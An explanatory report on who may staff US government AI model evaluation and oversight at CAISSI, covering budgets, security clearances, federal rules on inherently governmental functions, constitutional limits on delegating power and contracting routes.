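# Who may staff government AI evaluation and oversight: federal law, hiring routes and conflicts of interest

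## The government's AI testers and the shortage of staff

The United States government tests advanced AI models through a small office in the Department of Commerce, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Most Americans who could do its work have jobs at AI companies, universities and nonprofits. Federal law determines which tasks the government must reserve for its own officials, what kind of appointment or contract an outsider needs to do the rest, and which outside interests that person may keep.

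AI evaluation means testing an AI model to measure what it can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards work. AI oversight means the government decisions based on those tests, such as setting requirements, restricting a model or enforcing a rule.

### From access to advice

Evaluators first need access to the model. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and test it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that houses the center, reports one such assessment, of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The center needs the developer's consent to test a model that is still inside a company. NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release,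 according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The next step is the test itself, which is often a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Outsiders can supply benchmarks. In October 2026 the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Other tests need people throughout. In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weak points. In an uplift study, they measure how much better people do a task with AI's help.

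An evaluator learns little from running a benchmark once. Performance depends on scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and further attempts, so evaluators try many set-ups to find the most the model can do. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes evaluators then reading hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it reached an answer by brute force, or failed only because the question was flawed. An agency that receives only the final score cannot check for either. Finally, evaluators advise officials through reports, briefings and memos.

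CAISI measures AI systems but does not regulate them. In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press compares it with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes vehicles and publishes the data but also prescribes safety standards. In mid-2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the center seems to have tested the technology days before it went offline. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the tests had little influence on a decision that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders were fighting over.

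### CAISSI in late 2026

The center began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and serve as industry's main point of contact for testing (NIST, 2025). It took its present name in 2026, reflecting President Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". According to Transformer, its testing and research continued much as they had under President Biden.

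CAISSI is a research unit under NIST's director, with offices in Washington and San Francisco. By November 2026 it had no permanent head, had stopped publishing its model assessments and was reporting informally to a White House office, according to the Associated Press. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* lists six teams:

- Agent Security studies how attackers can hijack AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, or talk a model out of its safeguards.
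- Applied Systems measures AI in real workplaces and checks whether benchmarks measure what they should.
- Chem/Bio tests chemical and biological capabilities.
- Cyber tests whether models can find and exploit software flaws.
- Frontier Assessment works with companies on tests before release and compares American with foreign models.
- Partnerships manages the agreements with companies and helps to develop voluntary standards.

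None of the six was hiring on 30 September 2026.

The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute. A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years, brought its total for fiscal year 2026 to about $15 million. Transformer puts the British institute's funding at almost six times that total and its staff at more than three times the center's. The difference shows in the safety documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable, which credited the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and the American center with none.

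IFP, which campaigns for a larger budget for the center, estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including overhead. At that rate, $10 million would pay for about 28 people and leave nothing for outside contracts. The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for fiscal 2027. That is close to IFP's $26 million estimate for a minimal center, but far below the $84 million IFP thinks the center needs to carry out all its tasks under the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan.

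Even if the center had more money, companies would still take part by choice, and neither they nor other federal agencies would have a legal duty to act on its findings.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026, and it was published in the Federal Register three days later. Most of the order is about defending computer systems, but Section 3 covers advanced models and gives the lead to three departments: the Treasury; the Department of War (the Defense Department's secondary name), acting through the National Security Agency (NSA); and Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

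They had 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework with developers. The benchmarking process includes a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the NSA's director decides which models meet it. Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The president expressly ruled out treating the section as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

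The order does not mention CAISSI under any of its names. The lead departments must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, on the whole section, but the NSA's director does not have to consult Commerce before designating a model. Since CAISSI leads *unclassified* evaluations, the order in effect creates a second testing operation, which needs staff with security clearances.

It is unclear who will do this work. The order's only hiring measure directs the government's personnel office to widen recruitment of cybersecurity specialists. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing appropriations and does not specify which organisations should do technical work such as building the benchmarks. CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September.

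In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert in a position to catch errors. Liu proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which outside organisations run mainly for the government. Several already do AI and cybersecurity work for the agencies concerned.

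### Where the expertise is, and what it earns

*Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), by the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), gives the fullest account of the AI talent. LawAI's researchers interviewed current and former officials, consulted outside experts and searched public sources. They looked only at US citizens because they were interested in national security emergencies.

LawAI found the highest concentration of talent in the private sector. Frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety and security. The center, which one interviewee called the government's leading group on AI assessments, had slightly more than 20 staff in total. Universities have deep theoretical knowledge, but it is spread thinly across many departments. FFRDCs such as MITRE and RAND are the easiest to call on because they have more people with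 clearances and existing ties to agencies, though LawAI does not think they could supply enough people alone. Nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which tests models for dangerous capabilities, are more specialised and even smaller.

Other parts of government also have skilled staff, including the Energy Department's national laboratories, where one interviewee thought the shortage was less acute. The NSA's staffing numbers are secret. Chemical, biological and cyber evaluations need people with first-rate knowledge of both AI and a second field, such as biology or cybersecurity, and several interviewees said such people are exceedingly rare.

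LawAI calls its map of AI talent outside government a best guess, because companies seldom disclose who works on what and the government keeps no full list of its own experts. The field also changes from quarter to quarter. Still, errors in the map would not reverse the imbalance between hundreds of outside researchers and about 20 government testers.

Pay is part of the reason. In December 2025 the center advertised for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The upper figure matches the top of GS-15, the highest grade on the general federal pay scale. LawAI reported in November 2025 that top researchers at frontier companies can earn seven or even eight figures. Even $1 million is about five times the top advertised salary.

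That compares an ordinary government salary with the pay of the industry's top talent, so it overstates how much a typical engineer would give up. LawAI adds that federal salaries for technical specialists are generally lower than private offers, and that the gap widens with seniority. NIST can use special authorities to pay senior researchers above the GS-15 cap, and IFP expects the center to need them. Nonprofit staff tend to expect lower pay than company staff, which may make them easier to recruit.

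### Clearances and citizenship

Every CAISI employee must be a US citizen, even though the evaluations the center leads are unclassified. Classified work also requires a security clearance, an official finding that a person may see classified information. The relevant levels are Secret and Top Secret, and some intelligence material requires further approval beyond Top Secret. Non-citizens cannot hold a clearance, though agencies can sometimes grant them limited access.

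The rule excludes much of the field. LawAI notes that most people in the United States with doctoral-level AI expertise were born abroad. Some have since become citizens, so the rule does not exclude all of them.

Reported waiting times for security clearances depend on which cases and steps are counted. The trade site ClearanceJobs published the Defense Department vetting agency's 2026 averages for contractor staff. Ashley Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* compiles figures for the whole government from official reports. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* covers only the background investigation, and only the fastest 90% of cases.

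| Span of the process | Top Secret | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Start to finish, contractor staff, 2026 (ClearanceJobs) | 243 days | 197 days |
| Start to finish, whole government, early fiscal 2026 (Jones) | 205 days | 92 days, revised from 104 |
| Investigation only, fastest 90%, mid-2026 (Performance Accountability Council) | 60 days | 40 days |

The short times in the last row have improved from 157 and 68 days, but they leave out adjudication, the stage at which officials decide on the completed file. For contractor staff seeking Top Secret clearance, adjudication now takes 126 days, longer than the 97-day investigation. All of these figures are best read as rough estimates, because the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has found the data on clearance times too unreliable for the government to use in overseeing the process. Six to eight months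 is a fair planning assumption for a contractor's first clearance, but LawAI heard of waits of a year or more for the most sensitive access.

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of workers in vetting can start work after a preliminary decision, but its figure includes many jobs that involve no secrets, and only about half of agencies sent data. LawAI's experts said interim clearances can save several months, although some agencies then restrict the person's work so heavily that starting early is worth little. Some agencies tolerate almost no past drug use, while others overlook use from several years ago.

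A pre-release model evaluation may last only weeks. An agency that waits until the model arrives to start clearing outside experts will finish too late, so it has to choose them well in advance.

### Employee, detailee or contractor

An outsider can do this work in one of three legal positions. A federal employee holds a permanent or temporary government job. A detailee works temporarily at an agency while remaining on another employer's staff. A contractor is a company or person that supplies services under a contract and is not a federal employee.

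The hiring route affects how much of a tie a specialist keeps to an outside employer. A regular full-time employee normally leaves the old job, a detailee expects to return to it, and a contractor's staff never leave their firm. Requiring a complete break protects independence, but it deters some recruits. Specialists' knowledge also goes out of date after they leave, so someone who left a frontier company two years ago knows less about its newest models than someone who left last month.

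The people with the most current knowledge are also the most likely to own shares in a company whose models they would test. LawAI supports bringing in more outsiders for short periods, but concedes that those who plan to return to their employers may be biased towards them. It also notes that a company whose model had helped cause a crisis would benefit from having a role in the government's response. Doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers usually have fewer such conflicts of interest, but also less experience of working under operational pressure.

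The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, the main statute for lending staff to federal agencies, covers universities, nonprofits, research centers and other governments but excludes for-profit companies, so OpenAI and Google cannot use it to lend engineers to CAISI. Their engineers would have to take federal jobs, subject to federal ethics rules, or work under a contract, which would exempt them from most of the personal conflict-of-interest rules for federal employees.

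## Which AI oversight tasks only federal officials may perform

An agency can hire contractors for most of the work of testing an AI model, but not to make the government's decisions. Only federal employees may perform *inherently governmental functions*. Contractors may perform *closely associated functions* under extra supervision, because that work could expand into making government decisions. They may also perform *critical functions* if the agency keeps enough staff of its own to control its mission. The government's general lists of examples do not include AI testing, so an agency has to classify each task using the definitions.

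### The FAIR Act definition

The main definition of an inherently governmental function comes from the Federal Activities Inventory Reform (FAIR) Act of 1998, which describes it as one "so intimately related to the public interest" that federal employees must perform it. Congress passed the act to encourage agencies to buy more services from private firms. The act requires agencies to publish annual lists of the commercial activities their own employees perform, and those lists exclude inherently governmental functions.

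These functions involve discretion in applying federal authority, or value judgments in making decisions for the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Definitions of “Inherently Governmental Function” in Federal Procurement Law and Guidance*, a report from 2014, sets out the act's examples:

- binding the United States to act, or not to act, by contract, policy, regulation or order;
- protecting or advancing American interests through military or diplomatic action, court proceedings or contract management;
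- significantly affecting the life, liberty or property of private persons;
- appointing or directing federal officers and employees;
- exerting ultimate control over federal property and money.

Under the act, the tasks reserved for federal officials do not include gathering information for officials or giving them advice, opinions or recommendations. They also do not include routine internal services such as mail and building security.

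An export control on an AI model clearly meets the definition, since it binds the government and affects the developer's property. A report on what the model can do looks like information or advice. Tasks that look like advice but largely determine the decision are harder to classify.

The FAIR Act defines the work that only federal officials may perform, but executive policy and the procurement regulation are what bar agencies from contracting it out. For years these sources used slightly different wording, and in 2008 Congress told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to settle on a single definition.

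### The two tests in Policy Letter 11-01

The Office of Federal Procurement Policy (2011), part of OMB, responded with Policy Letter 11-01, which adopted the FAIR Act definition and added two tests for work that no statute or list already covers. A function that meets either test is inherently governmental.

One test is based on the nature of the function. Federal employees must perform acts that use the sovereign power of the United States, such as arresting a person, sentencing someone to prison or representing the country in an intergovernmental body, even when those acts leave no room for choice. The office conceded that this test may be of limited value.

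The discretion test matters more for AI. A contractor may not make a choice that commits the government to one course of action when others are open, unless existing rules limit that choice to a range of acceptable decisions. The rules must also subject the contractor's choices to meaningful oversight and, where necessary, an official's final approval.

The letter still lets contractors decide which techniques to use, whom to consult and how often to test. A firm testing a model's hacking ability could therefore choose its own scaffolding and number of attempts, but it could not decide, on the government's behalf, that the model was too dangerous to release.

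A contractor can also end up doing work reserved for federal officials without any formal power to decide. Under the letter, a contract is improper if the contractor's role is so extensive, or its product so close to the agency's final product, that the contractor effectively pre-empts the official's decision. The agency can prevent this by defining the contractor's role precisely and keeping enough trained staff to evaluate the work throughout the contract. It must also consider whether time pressure would make its final approval meaningless. If so, using federal employees may be the only way to keep control.

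The letter's appendix gives 24 examples of inherently governmental functions. Several bear directly on AI oversight:

- determining agency policy, including the content and application of regulations;
- approving licensing actions and inspections;
- choosing who receives grants and cooperative agreements;
- accepting or rejecting a contractor's services;
- drafting testimony to Congress.

A contractor may help draft a regulation under specific policy direction, but may not draft the agency's testimony about that regulation.

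An agency may not contract out a listed function, but the letter advises agencies to break each function into activities and classify each activity separately. A single contract to "evaluate" a model could cover writing software, interpreting results and deciding what the government should do, and the rules on contracting out differ for each.

### Duties attached to contracted work

The letter's examples of closely associated functions include analysing policy options, providing inspection services and helping to assess another contractor's performance. They also include work that might give a contractor access to confidential business information. Civilian agencies must give special consideration to using their own employees for such work. If an agency chooses a contractor instead, it must:

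- set limits on what the contractor may decide and arrange for officials to review those decisions;
- assign enough qualified employees, with the expertise to administer or perform the work;
- make sure that this supervision does not create an unauthorised personal services contract;
- identify contractors and their work wherever people might mistake them for the government's own;
- avoid or reduce conflicts of interest.

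With too little supervision, an AI evaluator working under contract could take over an official decision, but constant supervision could turn the evaluator into an unauthorised employee. When the government supervises a contractor's staff as if they were its own employees, the contract is one for personal services. An agency needs a statute's permission for such contracts because they bypass federal hiring rules. If an agency cannot keep control without supervising that closely, the letter tells it not to contract the work out.

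The rules on critical functions protect an agency's ability to carry out its mission, while those on closely associated work protect particular government decisions from a contractor's influence. A task can fall into both categories.

The Office of Federal Procurement Policy declined to list critical functions because they vary with each agency's mission. Evaluating models is CAISI's main work, so it is almost certainly a critical function there. The center would need employees who can specify the tests, propose alternatives and manage the results. It would also need a way to continue the work, with its own staff or another contractor, if a contractor defaulted.

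The center would struggle to meet that standard with a staff of about 20. One firm could run all the center's chemical and biological tests without breaking any rule on inherently governmental functions, but the center might be unable to replace that firm. An agency that depends too heavily on contractors for a critical function is supposed to draw up a plan to hire or train its own staff.

The same limits apply to FFRDCs, which may do closely associated and critical work under federal oversight, but not inherently governmental work. Mingyan Liu's proposal to involve them in frontier-model testing would therefore give the NSA's director outside experts to consult, but could not give those experts the power to designate models.

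### Subpart 7.5 and the written determination

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) governs most federal purchasing. Its Subpart 7.5 prohibits agencies from using contracts for inherently governmental functions. The current working text, on the government's *FAR Overhaul* page, gives 20 examples of these functions. It then lists work that may also count as inherently governmental, depending on how the contractor or the government handles it.

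The subpart applies to contracts for services, but not to federal appointments, advisory committees or personal services contracts that a statute permits. A specialist barred from a task as a contractor may therefore be able to do it as a federal appointee.

Each agency must have a procedure for checking proposed contracts. Whenever staff send the contracting officer a new or revised statement of work, the agency head or a designated official must determine in writing that none of the work is inherently governmental. Checking job titles against a list is not enough, because the official has to consider how far the actual conditions would restrict the discretion, responsibility or accountability of those who use the contractor's work. For a contract to test models, the official would need to know who will read the results, what evidence they will see and how long they will have.

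Agencies set the detailed procedures. Under the State Department's *607.503 Policy*, for example, the office requesting the work can use a standard form, and the contracting officer must send requests that raise substantial questions to a department lawyer.

Under Policy Letter 11-01, the file for a larger service contract should also show that officials can still consider other options and that the agency can manage any closely associated work. If the function is critical, the file should also show that the agency has enough capability of its own.

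### What the 2025–26 rewrite changed

In April 2025 President Trump ordered, through Executive Order 14275, a rewrite of the whole FAR. Agencies began using the new text through *class deviations*, which let them depart from the regulation before it is formally amended. The Department of Commerce, CAISI's parent department, adopted all the revised parts effective 15 January 2026 in its *PM 2026-06 FAR RFO Deviation* (2025).

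The working text keeps the ban, both lists, OMB's power to review agency decisions and the requirement for a written determination. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 7* (Koses, 2025) describes the edits to Subpart 7.5 as mainly plain language and reorganisation. Koses wrote it for the General Services Administration, a central purchasing agency. The main cut nearby was Subpart 7.3, which covered competitions between federal employees and private firms for the same work. Congress has blocked such competitions since 2008, so the cut has little practical effect.

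Policy Letter 11-01 reserves decisions on the "content and application" of regulations for federal employees, but the working text mentions only their application. This omission probably does not open writing the content of rules to contractors, because that work is still making policy for the government.

The formal change began in June 2026, when OMB announced the first of three packages of proposed rules. The FAR Council's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) proposes to move the material from Subpart 7.5 to a new Subpart 37.3, alongside other rules on service contracts. The proposal restores the word "content" and still requires a written determination, but no longer specifies which official must make it.

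The proposed subpart would require special oversight of contracts for recommendations, analyses and reports that can influence government decisions, which includes most outside AI evaluations. Agencies would have to assign enough qualified employees to watch for contractors taking over decisions, and ensure that documents contractors produce are marked as contractor work. Similar duties already exist elsewhere in the regulation. The FAR Council also proposes to delete a separate subpart on managing service contracts, which it considers too generic.

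The public had until 23 July 2026 to comment. According to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), the proposals do not state when the council expects to issue final rules.

Policy Letter 11-01 appears to still be in force. The best evidence is the September 2025 memorandum by Koses, which names it among the requirements that the rewrite retained. The letter matters because it contains the discretion test and the duties for critical functions, which Subpart 7.5 lacks. Its list of reserved work also includes four items that the subpart's list does not: combat, certain security operations, choosing grant recipients and representing the government before tribunals. An administration could probably withdraw the letter without new legislation, but the FAIR Act definition would remain.

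### Classifying the tasks in a frontier model test

The table applies these rules by analogy to a test of an advanced model. An agency could reach a different conclusion on the contestable tasks.

| Task | Likely category | Reason | Contestable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a benchmark | Open to contractors | The contractor designs a way to gather information | Yes, if its pass mark becomes the official threshold |
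| Running the benchmark | Closely associated for an unreleased model; otherwise open | Testers may see the developer's confidential information | No |
| Judging whether the model crosses a danger threshold | Inherently governmental if the judgment commits the government; closely associated if it is advice | Weighing uncertain evidence can decide the outcome | Yes |
| Drafting a standard | Closely associated | Contractors may draft policy documents, but officials must determine the content | Yes, if officials adopt the draft with little review |
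| Reviewing another contractor's tests | Closely associated | A contractor may recommend a rating, but officials must accept or reject the work | No |
| Recommending a restriction | Closely associated | The FAIR Act normally allows outside advice | Yes, if officials cannot check it |
| Imposing the restriction | Inherently governmental | The order binds the government and affects private property | No |

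Building a benchmark is usually ordinary technical work, but a problem arises when an agency adopts the contractor's threshold as its own definition of danger. Setting the threshold involves a value judgment, because a low one flags more harmless models and a high one misses more dangerous ones. The agency can keep that decision by setting the threshold itself, even if a contractor builds the test.

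The threshold judgment is the hardest to classify because even reporting a test score can involve judgment. Suppose officials decide that any model completing at least eight of ten simulated attacks needs further review, and a contractor reports that a model completed six. That count depends on the scaffolding and on how hard the testers tried, and with better tools the same model might have completed nine. Deciding that the testers tried hard enough can therefore determine whether the model gets further review. A federal employee should make that decision, or at least be able to challenge it.

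The same problem arises when the NSA's director designates covered frontier models. A contractor could run the tests and recommend a designation, but a contract under which the contractor's finding automatically led to a designation would need tight limits and real federal review. Under a voluntary framework, a designation is less coercive than an export control, but it is still an official decision about how the government will treat a model.

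A voluntary standard does not bind companies, so letting outsiders draft one is less risky than letting them draft a regulation. Officials must still decide what the agency recommends. If they publish a contractor's text because nobody on staff understands it well enough to propose changes, the contractor has in effect set the policy.

### When officials cannot check the advice

The argument that agencies can safely contract out all advice rests on the text of the FAIR Act, which expressly excludes advice and recommendations from its definition of inherently governmental functions. The exclusion also lets officials draw on the outside knowledge they need, since a ban on hiring people who might influence them would rule out most of those worth consulting.

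When the Office of Federal Procurement Policy drafted its policy letter, about 30,000 people sent a form letter urging it to reserve closely associated and critical functions for federal employees too. About 240 sent a different one because they worried the policy would discourage useful contracting. The office kept the narrower definition, partly because a wider ban could cut agencies off from federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs).

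The office still saw risks in contractors' advice. It wrote that when officials approve prices, their review of a contractor's draft must be meaningful. Approval is a "rubber stamp" if the government depends completely on the contractor's superior knowledge and cannot evaluate the draft's merits or consider alternatives. The office applied the same principle to other documents that officials must review and approve.

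Suppose a contractor reports that a new model cannot help a novice make a biological weapon. The official in charge receives a score and a summary two weeks before release. No one on the official's staff knows both biology and AI, and the contractor keeps the test logs. The official may legally reject the report but has no basis for doing so, which means that in practice the contractor has made the decision.

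The official could make an independent decision if they had the logs, a colleague who could rerun some of the tests, and time to get a second opinion. The contractor's task would be the same with or without these resources, but the advice is safe to contract out only if the agency is able to question it.

Officials do not have to know as much as the contractor. Governments could hardly function if they had to, and complete dependence is a high threshold. The letter does not specify how much checking is enough. Some commenters on the draft proposed a test based on whether the government could control the risks of using an outside agent. The office rejected it because it expected the test to cause confusion without identifying many more reserved functions.

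A second contractor can reveal errors in the first one's work, which is useful when federal experts are scarce. But when the two disagree, someone in government still has to choose between them. For AI evaluation, a sensible minimum would be for the agency to have access to the underlying records and at least one employee who can interpret them. GAO audits have examined what happens when agencies lack that capacity.

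### Constitutional limits on private power

The Constitution limits how much government power Congress can give to private parties, regardless of procurement rules. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let large coal producers and miners' representatives set hours and wages for others in the industry. The Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because it gave private parties power over competitors whose interests might conflict with theirs. A law that let the leading AI companies set binding safety rules for their rivals would face the same objection.

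Private bodies may help with oversight if a federal agency stays in charge. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld a coal law that let industry boards propose minimum prices and a federal commission approve, reject or change them.

The Court followed similar reasoning in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecommunications companies to pay for subsidised phone and internet services. A private nonprofit company estimates the cost of the subsidies, and the FCC uses this estimate in setting the charge. The Court voted six to three to uphold the arrangement because the nonprofit works under the FCC's rules and the FCC has the final say. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with the result but doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against delegating power to private parties.

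In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Congress had unconstitutionally let a private authority write national rules for horse racing. The court's reason was that the Federal Trade Commission could reject rules that conflicted with the statute but could not reject them on policy grounds. Congress then gave the commission power to change the rules. A law that made a private body's AI standards binding would be more likely to survive a similar challenge if it gave a federal agency the same power.

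*U.S. Telecom v. FCC* (2004) adds a limit based on statute. The FCC had let state regulators decide which parts of their networks established phone companies had to share with competitors. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that an agency cannot hand its decisions to an outside body without clear evidence that Congress allows it. The court held that agencies may ask outsiders for facts and advice but may not rubber-stamp their decisions. Since an agency needs Congress's permission to delegate its powers to a state government, it almost certainly needs permission to delegate them to an AI testing firm.

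These cases appear to allow contractors to test models and recommend action. An arrangement would be at much greater legal risk if a failing score from a testing company automatically blocked a release and no official could overturn it.

### The Appointments Clause

The Constitution's Appointments Clause also limits who within the government may exercise federal power. Anyone who holds a continuing federal office and exercises significant legal authority is an officer of the United States. The president appoints principal officers with the Senate's consent. Congress can let the president alone, the courts or the heads of departments appoint inferior officers, who work under a superior's direction. Ordinary employees do not need to be appointed in these ways.

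Congress therefore could not solve the problem simply by making a contractor's finding legally binding. An AI expert who permanently held the power to block models would probably be an officer, whatever the statute called the job, while an expert who only reports test results would not be. The Appointments Clause also applies to CAISI's own staff. A scientist who joined through ordinary hiring can advise the Commerce Secretary but may not be able to issue final orders to companies.

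Outside experts can lawfully hold binding power, as *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025) shows. The case concerned volunteer medical experts whose recommendations determine which preventive services most health insurers must cover without charge. The Supreme Court treated them as inferior officers and upheld their appointment by the Health Secretary, who can remove them at will and review their recommendations before they take effect. Congress could create a similar AI safety panel. If the panel's findings had legal force, its members would need valid appointments and a superior with real control over them.

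### Who can enforce the limits

The first check is internal. If agency officials find that a contractor is doing inherently governmental work, they must restore control through better oversight or bring the work in-house. The letter suggests timing new hiring so that the agency can end that part of the contract or decline to renew it. For AI testing, the shortage of specialists could slow that hiring.

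OMB officials can review and change an agency's classification of a task. Congress can reserve a task for federal employees by statute or refuse to fund contracts for it. The Congressional Research Service gives examples of such laws, including one that classifies federal employees at the National Energy Technology Laboratory as inherently governmental. Congress could decide who may perform the contestable AI tasks in the same way.

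Policy Letter 11-01 gives no one a right to sue. A company competing for a contract can argue that an agency has broken the FAR, either in court or in a bid protest to GAO, which hears complaints about federal contracting. But a bidder usually wants to win the work, so it has little reason to argue that no company may do it. GAO does consider such arguments, and in 2006 it rejected a claim that armed security contracts in Iraq unlawfully gave combat duties to private firms.

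Federal employees have more reason to object but are less able to sue. In 2001, the appeals court that hears most contracting cases ruled that employees and their union could not challenge the outsourcing of their work, because they were not bidders.

Courts also apply their own constitutional tests to decide which functions are inherently governmental. But a ruling that a function is inherently governmental under such a test would not necessarily stop the executive branch from contracting it out, according to the Congressional Research Service.

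The developer of a restricted model would have the clearest injury and the strongest reason to sue. It could argue that a contractor made the real decision and the official only signed it. But courts usually presume that officials did their jobs, and rarely question them about how they reached a decision. The developer would need evidence such as an official report copied from the contractor's draft, or records showing that no one examined the test results.

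A company's grounds for challenging a restriction in court also depend on the type of restriction. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agency action. A company facing controls like those the Commerce Department placed on Mythos and Fable in 2026 would have to rely mainly on constitutional claims, or on a claim that the department had plainly exceeded its powers.

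## Contractors, national laboratories and guest researchers

A federal agency can bring outsiders into AI evaluation without making them federal employees. It can buy the work, fund a research project, call on a research center that already serves the government, share a project with a company or nonprofit, or host a visiting researcher. CAISI has little money to buy work. Its partnerships with the company Scale AI and the nonprofit OpenMined are shared projects, which involve no federal payment to the partner.

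### Service contracts and task orders

An ordinary service contract suits a test that officials can describe in advance. The agency might request an assessment of how well a model finds software flaws, require full logs, and choose among competing firms. The winning firm then recruits, pays and manages the testers.

Choosing a firm can take up to two years, according to a federal estimate cited by LawAI, and by then the technology an agency set out to buy is often out of date. Since October 2025, agencies have been able to use faster, simplified procedures for most contracts worth up to $350,000. IFP estimates that one technical employee costs CAISI about that much a year, so a contract of this size would pay for a modest test but not a large programme.

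In an emergency, a contracting officer can cite "unusual and compelling urgency" to skip full competition and public notice, and a losing firm's protest to GAO does not hold up the work. But poor planning alone does not justify the exception, so it is a poor fit for routine testing of new models.

For recurring work, LawAI favours *indefinite delivery, indefinite quantity* contracts. The agency chooses one or more firms in advance, agrees on general terms and places a task order whenever it needs a test. Setting up the contract usually takes several months or more. Each task order then takes from a few weeks to two months.

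Even that may be too slow for testing before release. Early access under the June 2026 executive order lasts at most 30 days, so a task order that took two months would miss it entirely. The agency would have to place the order before the model arrived and settle the details of the test later.

Signing up several firms should keep prices down and make it easier to replace one that performs badly. LawAI warns that competition may still be weak, because a handful of companies employ much of the talent. It also doubts that agencies can rely on existing contracts. The General Services Administration's Alliant 2 contract covers AI and is open to agencies across the government, but its vendors mainly modernise computer systems.

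A standing contract can also shorten the wait for security clearances. A contractor's employee generally keeps a clearance while working for the same cleared firm and expecting to need access, so the agency could keep cleared testers on retainer and call on them when a model arrives.

### The ban on personal services contracts

An agency needs Congress's permission to supervise a contractor's staff as its own employees, an arrangement called a personal services contract. A lawful service contract can become a personal services contract if officials supervise the staff this way in practice, even if the written terms do not provide for it.

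The main question is whether officials supervise the contractor's staff more or less continuously. Before the 2025–26 rewrite, the FAR listed six warning signs:

- the contractor's staff work at a government site;
- the government supplies their main tools and equipment;
- their work directly serves the agency's own mission;
- federal employees do comparable work;
- the agency expects to need the service for more than a year;
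- the work by its nature requires government supervision.

No single sign is decisive, but a contract evaluator at CAISI could easily show all six. Suppose a firm sends a biologist to the center's San Francisco office for two years. The biologist uses the center's computers, sits beside federal evaluators and gets new instructions from their team leader each morning. The firm pays the biologist, who otherwise works as a member of the federal team.

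The center could avoid the problem by ordering a product. The contract would specify which risks to test, which records to keep and when to report, and the firm's own manager would assign the staff. Officials could still ask questions, reject a poor report and request further tests within the contract's scope, but they could not approve the biologist's leave or set daily tasks.

This separation suits a fixed benchmark better than red-teaming, where one surprising answer can change the next day's plan. Having to send every change through the firm's manager slows the work. Short task orders help, as does a contract that lets the firm choose its own methods, but neither allows officials and contractors to work as a single team.

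Congress has made several exceptions:

- Any agency with permission in its appropriations or another statute can obtain experts and consultants for up to a year, or intermittently for longer. The Commerce Department's annual appropriations acts have regularly included this permission.
- The Defense Department can sign personal services contracts that directly support its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, if the services are urgent or unique and it has no other practical way to get them.
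- The Department of Homeland Security can buy personal services for up to a year to meet an urgent need.

The NSA could therefore directly supervise an outside AI specialist when CAISI would have to rely on the general authority for experts. LawAI notes that people working under such contracts are generally not federal employees under the personnel laws, though other laws may treat them as employees.

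### Other transaction agreements

Some agencies can avoid much of federal purchasing law by using *other transaction agreements*. These fall outside the FAR, so the agency and its partners can negotiate their own terms and share costs. An agreement can cover a group of companies, universities and nonprofits, including firms that do not normally sell to the government. Agencies used them heavily during the COVID-19 pandemic, for example to develop vaccines.

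Congress has given this power to only a few agencies, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments. The Commerce Department has no general authority of this kind, so CAISI would need a partner agency or a new statute.

The agreements are meant for research and prototypes, and an agency should not use one mainly to buy services for itself. The NSA could probably use one to develop a secure system for testing models that companies will not hand over. LawAI doubts that an agency could use one simply to add AI specialists to its workforce.

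GAO has found that these agreements can take longer to award than ordinary contracts because the parties have to draft and negotiate all the terms. The FAR's usual audit and quality checks also do not apply, which makes it harder to measure whether the agreements work better than contracts.

### Why FFRDCs get closer access

A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) has a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors it. The agency uses the center for research problems that its own staff and ordinary contractors cannot handle as effectively. MITRE and RAND, both nonprofits, each run several FFRDCs.

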